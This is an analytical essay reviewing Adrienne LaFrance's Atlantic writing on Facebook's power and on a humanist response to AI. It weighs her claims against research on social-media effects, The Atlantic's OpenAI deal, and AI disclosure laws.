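# Adrienne LaFrance's Atlantic essays on techno-authoritarianism and AI

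## LaFrance's career and her early reporting on robots and algorithms

Adrienne LaFrance is an American journalist and the executive editor of The Atlantic. Between 2020 and 2024 she wrote four essays for the magazine on the power of large technology companies. "Facebook Is a Doomsday Machine" came out in December 2020, and "The Largest Autocracy on Earth", also about Facebook, followed in the autumn of 2021. In the summer of 2023 she called for a humanist response to AI in an essay titled "The Coming Humanist Renaissance" online and "In Defense of Humanity" in print. In the fourth essay, she accuses Silicon Valley's leaders of an authoritarian ideology. It went online in January 2024 as "The Rise of Techno-Authoritarianism" and ran in the March 2024 issue as "The Despots of Silicon Valley".

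The two Facebook essays concern the social web, the part of the internet built around platforms where users post and share, such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X). The later two also cover AI. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. OpenAI's founding aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do. Artificial superintelligence would surpass people at most intellectual tasks.

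LaFrance covered other subjects before technology. According to Aspen Ideas' *Adrienne LaFrance*, a speaker biography, she worked in Hawaiian radio and at an alternative weekly, and ran the Washington bureau of Honolulu Civil Beat, a news site, where she covered Congress, federal elections and money in politics. She also wrote for Nieman Journalism Lab, a Harvard publication about the news business. Immediately before joining The Atlantic, she was a national reporter at Project Thunderdome, the central newsroom of the newspaper chain Digital First Media.

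LaFrance joined The Atlantic in 2014 as an editor. Her author page from that December lists her as a senior associate editor overseeing the website's Technology Channel. By 2016 the masthead listed her as a staff writer. She became editor of the website in 2017 and executive editor in 2019. Nieman Lab noted that she was the first woman to hold the latter post in the magazine's 162 years.

### The technology reporter

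In December 2015 LaFrance published *The High-Stakes Race to Rid the World of Human Drivers*, a long feature on the competition among Google, Apple, Tesla, Uber and the established carmakers to build a driverless car. She asked who was ahead and which of two approaches would succeed. Tesla and most carmakers were adding driver-assistance features one at a time, so that the human would gradually do less, while Google wanted a car that needed no human driver from the start.

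Google had tried automating driving gradually and abandoned the approach. In 2012 it lent volunteers a car that could drive itself on the freeway, had them promise in writing to pay attention, and told them they would be on camera. They stopped paying attention anyway, and one turned round at 65 miles an hour to look for a laptop on the back seat. LaFrance found similar behaviour among Tesla owners, who posted videos of themselves with their hands off the wheel. She also cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road for 26 percent longer than drivers using only cruise control. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, told her that the danger is in partial automation, where neither the person nor the car is clearly responsible.

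Much of the feature is about corporate power, though LaFrance does not put it that way. Apple and Uber refused to talk to her for months. Uber had reportedly hired 40 robotics researchers away from Carnegie Mellon University. Gerdes said Google had better data on the problem than the universities, the government, the carmakers or any rival. Larry Burns, a former General Motors executive who was advising Google, calculated that a company that captured a tenth of the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, at ten cents of profit a mile, would make $30 billion a year. LaFrance's later essays use facts like these as evidence against the companies, but in 2015 she presents them as colourful details of an exciting race. She ends by allowing that scepticism is sensible, then adds that "it would be inhuman not to try to build them anyway."

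The hope came from the prospect of fewer road deaths. Three months earlier, she had written about driverless cars as a public-health measure in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save 300,000 Lives Per Decade in America*. The newsletter NextDraft credited the article to her in *Life is a Highway*. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013. Researchers thought driverless cars might cut deaths by up to 90 percent by midcentury, which would save 29,447 lives a year, or nearly 300,000 in ten years. This estimate uses the top of the researchers' range, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

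A darker Atlantic article from the same month, *Not Even the People Who Write Algorithms Really Know How They Work* (2015), also appears to be LaFrance's. Reposted copies lack a byline, but the main interviewee is Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon and a former Google vice president, and LaFrance mentions in the driverless-car feature that she spoke to him that September. The article is about why websites show different things to different people. Moore said that often nobody can explain it, including the engineers. A system that recommends films trains itself on the behaviour of earlier viewers. It may weigh 2,000 or 100,000 pieces of information, down to the colours on the poster, and it averages over all of them, so there is no single reason for a recommendation.

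This matters for loans, though hardly for films. The article cites a patent filing in which Facebook described how a lender could check the credit ratings of an applicant's friends on the network and reject the application if the average was too low. Society forbids lenders to use certain facts about a person, but Moore said that engineers may be unable to tell whether a system has used one indirectly. The article concludes that algorithms become more dangerous as they become more complex.

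The two complaints here call for different remedies. The first is that American law put almost no limits on the collection of personal data, so companies could build profiles of people who had no idea what was in them. A legislature could change that. The second is that even the people who build these systems cannot trace a particular result to its causes. No disclosure rule would fix that, because the company has no explanation to disclose. The evidence for so general a claim is thin, consisting of one expert and a patent that shows what Facebook had thought of, not what it was doing. But the technical point about machine learning was sound, and it applies even more to the much larger models behind generative AI.

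LaFrance connected opacity with control in "What Is a Robot?", published in March 2016. The German site netzpolitik.org discussed her article the next day in Jonjic-Beitter's *What is a Robot, Really?*, and the trade publication Nextgov reprinted it as *What Exactly is a Robot?* (2016). She asked roboticists the title question, and they disagreed. Most said a robot must have a body, which rules out chatbots and search algorithms. Alonzo Kelly of Carnegie Mellon was willing to count a dishwasher. Moore, whom she interviewed again, thought the word mattered much less than how far a machine runs without human guidance. LaFrance sided with Moore, arguing that what matters is who is in control and whether people understand that autonomy comes in degrees.

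Her historical examples, in which audiences thought a machine was acting on its own when a person was operating it, support this better than the definitions do. Eric, a metal man who toured from London to New York in the late 1920s telling jokes in an English accent, probably spoke through a hidden person or a radio link. Ajeeb, a chess-playing automaton popular in New York in the 1880s, had a man inside.

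LaFrance describes the modern version of the trick as making a machine look harmless. Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab asked people to watch small cockroach-like robots and then smash them with a mallet. People were more likely to hesitate if they had first read that their robot was called Frank and liked the colour red. Companies can make use of this effect. LaFrance cites a Bloomberg report that a Google communications director did not want the public to associate the company's friendly-looking cars with the humanoid machines of Boston Dynamics, which Google then owned. Christopher Atkeson, another Carnegie Mellon roboticist, told her that the early computer business had also profited from making computers seem stupid. The law professor Neil Richards and the computer scientist William Smart warned that people who treat a robot as a companion forget who programmed it, and may write laws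 to suit its appearance instead of its function.

John Markoff, a veteran technology reporter at The New York Times, uses the strongest language in the article. He said that people in their twenties and early thirties lived in a soup of algorithms telling them where to eat and whom to date, and called this "sort of soft fascism". He complained that nobody was asking whether the machines worked in their interest. LaFrance neither adopts nor disputes Markoff's phrase, so it is not evidence that she already held the views in her 2024 essay. She raises a milder concern herself, writing that people would have to decide how much control to give up and might not be able to answer until power had already shifted irreversibly. She ends hopefully, suggesting that robots may enlarge what it means to be human and noting that humans built them.

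By early 2016, LaFrance was already writing about opacity and control, with corporate power mostly in the background. In these articles she does not say that the companies govern people and need their consent to do so, or that their leaders share a political creed. The only remedy she presents is a public conversation, which was Markoff's suggestion. Genre explains some of the difference between these articles and the essays, since reporters quote other people's opinions and essayists are expected to give their own. The articles' optimism is harder to attribute to genre, because it appears in the closing lines, where LaFrance speaks for herself.

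### What an executive editor does

Jeffrey Goldberg, The Atlantic's editor in chief, has the last word on what the magazine publishes. The executive editor is a senior editor who works under him and runs a large part of the newsroom. When LaFrance took over the website in 2017, she managed its daily editorial operations and reported directly to Goldberg, according to *The Atlantic promotes Matt Thompson to executive editor*, a notice from the trade association FIPP. When she became executive editor two years later, she kept the website and oversaw video, podcasts and cross-platform projects, according to MediaPost's *LaFrance Upped To 'Atlantic' Executive Editor*. Two other editors, Don Peck and Denise Wills, continued to lead the print teams.

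The Atlantic's business side is separate from its newsroom. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive since 2021 and a former editor in chief of Wired, told Parker Molloy in an autumn 2025 interview, *Running on AI*, that he had no control over the journalism and no idea what the magazine would run that day. If Goldberg decided to publish one story a year, Thompson said, the chief executive would have to build a business around it.

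LaFrance ran The Atlantic's technology section in 2014, wrote for it, and from 2017 supervised the website where much of the magazine's AI reporting appears. These roles gave her influence over its technology coverage, but they don't show that she shaped any particular AI story, and none of these notices and interviews credits her with commissioning one. She wrote her four essays as one of the most senior people at the magazine that published them, which gave her a freedom few technology critics have.

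### The deal with OpenAI

On 29 May 2024, The Atlantic and OpenAI announced a partnership. ChatGPT would be able to draw on the magazine's articles, with credit and a link, and the magazine's product team would get early access to OpenAI's technology for an experimental site called Atlantic Labs. The Atlantic's press release (2024) also said that the editorial team would have no part in Labs and that AI was not being used to create the magazine's journalism. OpenAI's version, *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), omits both statements.

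Thompson made the deal and has defended it ever since. He gave the fullest account of its terms that July in an interview with The Verge, *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI could train its models on the magazine's archive for two years. The Atlantic got credits to build tools with OpenAI's software, a place in a planned search product, and a fee that Thompson would not disclose. His interviewer objected that OpenAI would keep the benefit of the training after it stopped paying. Thompson replied that OpenAI trains each new model from scratch and had agreed to destroy the data, so any model built after the two years would need another deal.

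The alternative was to sue, as The New York Times had done. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) pointed out that publishers who sued might end up with more money. Nilay Patel, a former copyright lawyer who interviewed Thompson for The Verge, called the copyright question a coin flip. Thompson said The Atlantic had considered suing OpenAI and decided against it. He also argued that signing would help the Times, because courts deciding whether a use is fair consider the harm to the market for the original work, and licensing deals are evidence that a market exists.

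Staff were angry about the OpenAI deal, partly because they had learned of it from other people. A day after the announcement, The Atlantic Union (2024), which represents editorial, business and technology employees, complained that both companies had refused to answer questions about the terms and had pointed staff to outside news reports. It demanded the contract terms and a meeting. Harrison Dupré reported in *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI* that journalists also wrote to the magazine's leadership, insisting that AI could not replace them. Thompson later said on the Masters of Scale business podcast, in *How to save a magazine*, that no decision had brought him more hatred inside the company, and that the newsroom had run several stories attacking the deal.

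That last detail is stronger evidence of the separation between business and journalism than Thompson's assurances, and the best available. The newsroom also kept reporting on the subject. Nine days after the announcement, staff writer Charlie Warzel suggested in an article, excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024), that OpenAI cared less about training data than about live access to news sites for its search tools.

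The two years of training rights should have expired in about May 2026, and it is unclear whether the companies renewed them. In late 2025, Thompson described the partnership as still in force. On Masters of Scale he said he was still certain he had been right to sign, but that one-off licence fees were not a lasting solution for publishers. He also said The Atlantic was a party to another lawsuit, which he did not name. In September 2026 he was a guest on Channels with Peter Kafka to discuss what the deal, in the programme's words, "has and hasn't delivered". *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* (Tani, 2026) reports that his own podcast about AI has since caused friction at the magazine.

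LaFrance does not appear in the public statements for or against the deal. The last of her four essays was published four months before the companies announced it, so OpenAI's money is a poor explanation for anything in them. It is fairer to ask whether the money has influenced what The Atlantic has published about OpenAI since. The magazine also has reasons not to be lenient. Publishers have a commercial grievance against AI companies, and Thompson, who likes the technology, told Molloy that those companies took The Atlantic's work "in the middle of the night" and lied about it. Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs, owns the magazine, so a Silicon Valley fortune supports the publication that carries LaFrance's attacks on the industry.

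## Facebook as a doomsday machine and as an autocracy, 2020 and 2021

LaFrance published *Facebook Is a Doomsday Machine* on 15 December 2020. For years she had wanted Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, to admit that he ran a media company and to answer for its contents as a magazine editor would. She once put this to him, and he laughed. She drops the idea in the essay because an editor controls what a magazine prints, and she no longer believes that anyone controls Facebook.

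### The doomsday machine

The comparison comes from Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, who described the device in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. A computer deep underground is connected to sensors in American cities. If the sensors detect radiation suggesting nuclear explosions in, say, three cities at once, the computer sets off enough warheads to end all life on Earth, and nobody can call it off. The machine is meant to deter attack, since an enemy who knows about it has no reason to strike. Kahn still thought it would be immoral to build one, because the computer might make a mistake and even a tiny chance of that is too high when everyone's life is at stake. He also objected to giving people control of the trigger, because he thought no person should have that much power.

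Because LaFrance applies both of Kahn's objections to Facebook, she makes two claims that seem to conflict. She writes that not even Zuckerberg can control his product, and also that he may be the most powerful person on the planet. Her best example shows him in control. Days after the 2020 presidential election, according to a New York Times report she cites, he approved an algorithm change that raised reliable news sources in people's feeds and buried hyper-partisan pages. This does not reassure LaFrance, because if the algorithm isn't running unsupervised, one man can alter what billions of people see.

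Megascale is LaFrance's own word, modelled on "megadeath", a Cold War unit meaning a million deaths. It describes a platform so large that it "can harm society just by existing". Facebook then had 2.7 billion monthly users. She does not specify how large is too large. She cites the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who put the number of stable relationships a person can maintain at about 150, and the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who told her the best size for a social platform is between 20 and 20,000 people. But Zuckerman was estimating the size at which members can still connect with one another, and a platform could be far too big for that and still do little damage.

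Her account of how size leads to harm starts with advertising. Advertisers pay for large audiences that keep clicking, so Facebook pursues both size and engagement. Its reaction buttons make responding effortless, and users begin to post whatever provokes a strong response. Every click also adds detail to Facebook's profile of the user, and advertisers, political campaigns and propagandists can use these profiles to find the people they are most likely to sway. About 15,000 moderators try to remove the worst of the resulting content, but they are too few, speak too few languages, and can't keep up with the algorithm.

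If this is right, moderation only addresses problems that the business model keeps producing. LaFrance has some evidence for this in a Times report that people used Facebook less when it reduced posts it had classed as "bad for the world", and that the company then chose a level of reduction that kept them coming back. She is equally doubtful about fact-checking, light regulation and a federal antitrust suit, all of which rest on the assumption that the social web was sound until something went wrong.

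LaFrance concedes that Facebook cannot flatten a city in an instant, and that Kahn's machine was meant to prevent the end of the world while Facebook began with a bored, tipsy undergraduate. She still calls megascale "nearly the existential threat that megadeath is", but nothing in the essay supports a claim that large. She also passes over a difference that matters more for policy. Kahn's machine would destroy the world the first time it acted, so nobody could learn from its mistakes. Facebook makes mistakes daily, but most are survivable and it can correct them, so Kahn's reasoning that no error rate is low enough does not apply to it.

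LaFrance wants people to consider quitting Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and to build smaller alternatives that do not depend on harvesting data or on central control. She also wants a new moral framework for living with the social web, on the scale of the Enlightenment, which she regards as partly a reaction to the printing press. She says little in the essay about what this framework would contain. She returned to the idea in 2023, prompted by AI.

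### The autocracy

The second essay went online on 27 September 2021 as *The Largest Autocracy on Earth* and appeared in the November issue as *Facebookland*. It opens with Albert Einstein's 1947 proposal in The Atlantic for a single world government to protect humanity from the atomic bomb. LaFrance writes that Zuckerberg is building an imitation of such a government for worse reasons. By then Facebook had 2.9 billion monthly users, more than the populations of China and India combined, and had earned $54 billion from advertising in six months.

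In *The Largest Autocracy on Earth*, LaFrance lists what a nation needs: land, a currency, a philosophy of governance and people. Her example for land is weak, a joke about Zuckerberg's 1,300 acres in Hawaii. For currency she points to Diem, a digital payment system that Facebook was developing. Diem never launched, and its backers sold the technology in early 2022, so that example no longer applies.

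LaFrance makes a stronger case about Facebook's governance. In 2009, after users revolted against new terms of service, Zuckerberg invited them to comment on a Bill of Rights and Responsibilities. He called the terms a governing document and said that if Facebook were a country, it would be the sixth most populous in the world. *The Political Effects of Social Media Platforms on Different Regime Types* (2021) quotes him as saying that Facebook is in many ways "more like a government than a traditional company". Facebook set up an Oversight Board to rule on hard moderation cases, much as a court would, and was considering a commission on election matters, which LaFrance compares to a legislature. She thinks these bodies are for show. Facebook hires and pays the board's members. Zuckerberg controls about 58 percent of the voting shares, so nobody inside the company can overrule or remove him,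 which makes "autocracy" a nearly literal description of how it is run.

She considers people the most important item. She borrows political scientist Benedict Anderson's idea that a nation exists because its members, most of whom will never meet, imagine themselves as a community. In her view, Zuckerberg encourages users to imagine that they belong to a democracy.

LaFrance calls Facebook not just a state but a hostile foreign power, engaged in a cold war with the democracies. Hillary Clinton had told her that talking to Zuckerberg sometimes felt like negotiating with a foreign power. As evidence, LaFrance cites the company's drive to expand, its part in undermining elections, and its warnings that regulating its currency would help China. She takes these warnings as a sign that Facebook competes with China as a country would. She also asks whether Americans would tolerate the same conduct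 from Russia.

LaFrance's practical proposals are modest given her cold-war comparison. She says the country needs a civil-defence strategy as well as regulation. Companies could withhold advertising, as governments withhold trade from a dictatorship, but she admits that earlier boycotts by firms such as Coca-Cola had little effect. Employees could walk out en masse, which would take extraordinary courage. Users could abandon Facebook and Instagram as a civic duty, though if a billion left, two billion would remain. She does not ask the government to do anything it would do to an actual hostile power, such as imposing sanctions or expelling the company, and the comparison serves mainly to change how readers feel about using Facebook.

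A month later, after a large leak of internal Facebook documents, LaFrance (2021) wrote that the company studies the harm it does to people and then carries on. She was now accusing Facebook of making a choice, whereas the doomsday essay had described a design failure, a machine nobody can control.

### Evidence on Facebook's effects

In both essays, LaFrance complains that Facebook experimented on its users without telling them. The best-known case is the mood experiment that Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), a Facebook researcher and two academics, described in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, they altered the feeds of 689,003 people. For some people, each friend's post containing a positive word had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded, and for others the same applied to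 posts containing a negative word. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The effects were tiny, ranging from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, when researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Kramer and colleagues replied that at Facebook's size even the smallest would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. This is LaFrance's argument about megascale, made by people who could change what users saw. However, the study only counted words, and a slightly gloomier status update is weak evidence of a gloomier person. Kramer and colleagues also treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and the journal later published an expression of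 concern about that.

Voting is a firmer example, because researchers could check it against public records. In 2010 Facebook showed 61 million American users a message encouraging them to vote. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, a follow-up study, the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, roughly one recipient in a thousand, and another 280,000 voted because of its effect on their close friends. Facebook assigned the message at random, but a company that chose whom to remind could swing a close election with effects of this size, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

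LaFrance's gravest charge is that military officials used Facebook to carry out genocide. She means Myanmar, where the army drove out the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in 2017. The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that there were grounds to investigate and prosecute senior commanders for genocide. It called Facebook "a useful instrument" for spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. But the mission did not say how much violence the posts had caused. It called for an independent investigation of that question and regretted that Facebook could not supply figures for Myanmar.

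UN investigators later traced 43 Facebook pages to a single network with clear ties to the army, according to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024). The pages shared administrators and internet addresses, and often published the same material within minutes of one another. Some posed as celebrity or entertainment pages. The investigators counted 10,485 items of hate speech on them, according to Prothom Alo's news report *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*. Facebook removed all 43 in August 2018, a year after the army's campaign began.

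Myanmar is the strongest evidence in either essay that Facebook can contribute to mass violence, but it fits the doomsday analogy badly. The country's army ran a covert propaganda operation, and Facebook failed to stop it. Better moderation would have helped a great deal, though LaFrance thinks it cannot be enough. Moderation is still patchy. Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, recently monitored more than 600 hate posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Facebook deleted half of the posts on its own site during the monitoring, and most of the rest stayed up after the group reported them.

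The evidence from the United States is much less favourable to LaFrance. During the 2020 election, academics worked on a series of large experiments with Facebook's parent company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, but after three months their political knowledge, their views on issues and their hostility to the other party had not measurably changed.

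Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber directly. For 23,377 users, they cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from about 54 percent to 36 percent over three months. They found no detectable change in eight measures of political attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues (2024) reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* that paying people to deactivate their accounts had close to no effect on polarization, turnout or belief in the election's legitimacy. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *New results on Facebook advertising* (2025), reproduced the abstract of another experiment, in which researchers removed political advertisements from tens of thousands of feeds for six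 weeks and found no detectable effect on knowledge or polarization. This result counts against LaFrance's claim that campaigns use personal data to manipulate voters.

The timing of the experiment is a bigger problem than Meta's involvement. Nyhan and colleagues say that the academics had the final word on the analysis and that Meta could not block publication. But their experiment ran until 23 December 2020, so it overlapped with the emergency change to the algorithm that LaFrance describes. For part of the period, Facebook had deliberately made the "normal" feed tamer. The experiments also changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people, while more than 200 million others in the country kept theirs as they were. If Facebook has altered how politicians campaign and what newspapers cover, someone who leaves for six weeks is still affected by those changes.

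In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, without the company's help. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on users' politics, as in the Meta studies. Switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events to the right by about 0.12 standard deviations. The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off would miss this kind of effect. The shift is also close to the smallest that the study by Nyhan and colleagues could have ruled out. Neither change made users more hostile to the other party, and results from X under Elon Musk may not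 apply to Facebook.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version published in *Science*, 2025) did find an effect on hostility. In the summer of 2024, the researchers gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they scrolled. A language model scored political posts for signs such as partisan animosity and support for political violence, and the extension moved high-scoring posts down for some people and added more of them for others. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes. They measured these feelings the day after the experiment ended, so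 nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

These results support parts of LaFrance's argument that advertising leads platforms to provoke their users. The experiments on both companies' platforms found that algorithmic feeds hold people's attention, and hostile posts make people angrier while they scroll. The claim she relies on most, that hostility keeps people there, is less well supported. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, and that pushing them down had no measurable effect on how much people used X, although their sample was too small to exclude a modest drop. Guess and colleagues found that Facebook's algorithm showed people more uncivil posts than a chronological feed did, but fewer posts from untrustworthy sources. If a platform can demote hostile material without losing much use, the harm depends less on its architecture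 than LaFrance thinks, and the remedies she dismisses as too optimistic are worth trying.

### Leaving Facebook and breaking it up

An obvious objection to the second essay is that Facebook has no police or army. It cannot jail or tax anyone, and users who dislike Zuckerberg's rule can close their accounts, which is much easier than emigrating from a dictatorship. LaFrance partly concedes this when she writes that users choose to live under his rule, and her main remedy, a mass departure, depends on their being free to leave.

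The Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth compared the site to sugar and defended people's right to consume too much of it. LaFrance answers that the freedom to ruin yourself does not include the freedom to ruin a democracy. This is also her best reply to the objection that users can leave. Closing an account does not protect a person from neighbours who still read Facebook, just as staying offline did not protect Rohingya villagers. LaFrance adds that Facebook keeps profiles of people who never joined. Where Facebook is most people's only route to the internet, as it was in Myanmar, leaving means giving up much more than one website.

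This reply establishes that Facebook has power over people who never agreed to it, which is the point LaFrance's argument most needs, but that power does not make Facebook a state. A chemical company that poisons a river also harms people who never bought its products, and the usual response is to regulate it. Calling Facebook a foreign power suggests that regulation is inadequate without showing that it is. Facebook is also based in the United States, so the U.S. government can act against it in ways it cannot act against China.

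The United States tried one of them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Facebook on 9 December 2020, six days before the doomsday essay appeared. It accused the company of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family, and asked the court to undo the purchases. On 18 November 2025 the federal judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta has a monopoly now and had failed to do so, because people increasingly use Facebook and Instagram to watch videos from strangers, and TikTok and YouTube are close substitutes for that. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

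The ruling weakens LaFrance's portrayal of a company whose users have no alternative. It weakens her concern about size less, because a platform can have strong competitors and still reach billions of people. She was also right that even a successful antitrust suit would not address that concern. Her 2021 figure of 2.9 billion users covered only Facebook itself, and Meta would have kept those users after selling Instagram and WhatsApp.

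## The call for a humanist response to AI, 2023

On 5 June 2023 LaFrance renewed her 2020 call for a new moral framework, this time writing about AI. A line under the print headline calls for "a cultural and philosophical movement to meet the rise of artificial superintelligence".

### Emerson in Paris

LaFrance (2023) opens *In Defense of Humanity* on 13 July 1833, when Ralph Waldo Emerson visited the natural history collection at the Jardin des Plantes in Paris. He was 30 and had recently resigned as a minister in Boston. Looking at butterflies, lumps of amber and carved seashells, he felt overwhelmed by how closely everything in nature was connected, including human beings. The visit inspired his lecture "The Uses of Natural History" and helped lead him to the beliefs he shared with the transcendentalists, a circle of New England writers who trusted personal observation and intuition over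 inherited doctrine.

LaFrance sets the visit in a time when factories, steamships, locomotives, the telegraph and the camera were changing America, and people felt both exuberant and frightened. Some of these changes came after the visit, as Samuel Morse sent his first telegraph message between cities in 1844. In her reading, Emerson, one of The Atlantic's founders, showed people how to find agency, individuality and wonder in a mechanised world by looking at it for themselves. She quotes his remark that anyone could be a "definer and map-maker" of the human condition. WNYC's *A Call for a Humanist Movement to Balance AI* (2023), a radio interview broadcast that week, summed up her argument as a call for an Emerson of today.

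The analogy works well in one respect, since neither Emerson nor LaFrance opposes machines. In an 1844 lecture, Emerson compared railroad iron to a magician's rod. His individualism fits her purpose less well, because "Self-Reliance", his best-known essay, praises the nonconformist, while she wants people to adopt shared norms. An essay from the Emerson Society helps reconcile the two by arguing that self-reliance also meant being responsible to society. It warns that people can use AI to usurp "choice and originality", which it considers the most human qualities.

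The larger difficulty is that transcendentalism had little effect on industry. Massachusetts limited factory work for women and children to ten hours a day in 1874, four decades after Emerson's visit, and workers' campaigns deserve most of the credit. The transcendentalists' influence was slower and less direct. For example, Henry David Thoreau's essay on civil disobedience later inspired Gandhi and Martin Luther King. That legacy is impressive, but it took generations to develop, and LaFrance thinks machines will overtake people soon.

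### The power of defining ideals

In *The Coming Humanist Renaissance* (2023), LaFrance concedes that machines will "soon be cognitively superior to us all", that today's "tech barons" hold concentrated power, and that ordinary people can seem to have no hope of influencing what the barons build. But she argues that there is "tremendous power in defining ideals", even unattainable ones, and that people have to try because so much is at stake. High stakes are a reason to try, but they don't show that trying would work.

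In an interview for *Technically Optimistic*, a podcast from Laurene Powell Jobs's company Emerson Collective, LaFrance described how a humanist response to AI might work. She said too many people had accepted the internet passively, assuming that technology companies were so powerful that everyone had to live with the results. If enough people defined how they wanted to use AI, she argued, the culture would change, and the new norms could then inform regulation, "if that's appropriate". She allowed that this might be too optimistic.

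In the same interview, she called AI possibly the most consequential thing humans have ever made. She believed it would save lives, described its scientific potential as immense, and said it could take over mundane tasks. She also thought it could make provocative art, so she did not think art was what set people apart.

Her own answer was that people die. Because their time is limited, they feel an urgency to seek knowledge and one another's company. This definition has an advantage over those based on ability, which must be narrowed whenever a machine learns to do something new. But animals die too, so the definition depends on people knowing they will die and living differently because of it. It also doesn't explain why people should do their own thinking when a machine could do it better. LaFrance's reason is that relying on AI for nearly everything may dull people's artistic and intellectual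 instincts.

Other humanist critics would not have conceded that the machines will be superior. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argues that calling AI "superhuman" implicitly erases what is most important about being human. Her objection concerns what people should value, so it holds however capable the machines become. Noema's late 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* treats the prospect of superintelligence as a story that serves AI companies, because it turns questions about their accountability and about workers' jobs into abstract puzzles about consciousness and control. But the prediction could serve the companies and still be correct. LaFrance's position is more robust here, since she takes the prospect seriously and still asks who holds the power.

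### Disclosure and human-only spaces

LaFrance's most concrete proposal is that people should disclose whenever AI "is present or has been used in communication". She hopes this would encourage people to create a less anonymous web and more human spaces, some of them closed to AI.

Parts of this are now law in the EU, where the AI Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in the text, images, sound and video that their systems generate. For generators already on the market, EU lawmakers postponed the deadline for these marks to 2 December 2026. Organisations must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

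American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in long conversations. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and reminders every three hours for users the operator knows to be minors.

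These laws regulate what companies and other organisations owe the public, but LaFrance's rule also covers what people owe one another. The EU exempts personal, non-professional use, so someone can legally send a friend an AI-written condolence letter without disclosing that AI wrote it. LaFrance would want the sender to disclose it, which only a norm could require.

Such a norm would be hard to keep because people have a reason to stay silent about using AI. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments and found that people who admitted using AI for their work were trusted less than people who said nothing. People exposed by someone else were trusted even less, but exposure is unlikely when readers cannot recognize AI writing. In a 2025 Turing test by Jones and Bergen, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which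 was instructed to adopt a persona. They picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time.

The rule also needs a threshold. Taken literally, it covers translation software and spelling correction, and readers would learn nothing from a label on nearly every message. Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, called AI "the best editorial tool we've ever had" when talking to Molloy about writing his book on running. LaFrance asks for this sort of openness, but readers of a book would probably also want to know whether AI had checked the facts or written the sentences.

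Human-only spaces need a way to keep machines out. Making everyone prove who they are would expose dissidents and abuse victims who need anonymity, and give companies more of the personal data LaFrance does not want them to have. World, the best-known scheme for proving that someone is human, scans people's irises. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, proposes a less intrusive method, in which a trusted body confirms once that someone is a person, and that person can then prove it to websites without revealing a name. This would keep out automated accounts, but it could not stop a verified human from pasting in a chatbot's words.

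### Talking to machines and to people

LaFrance also wants people to recommit to deeper relationships. She accepts that video calls can overcome distance, but thinks they are a poor substitute for meeting in person, especially for learning and creative work. Brucks and Levav tested the claim about creative work in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022). They asked 602 people, working in pairs, to invent uses for a product, and the pairs who met in person came up with more ideas than those who worked by video. The video pairs were no worse at choosing their best idea, so the loss is narrower than LaFrance suggests.

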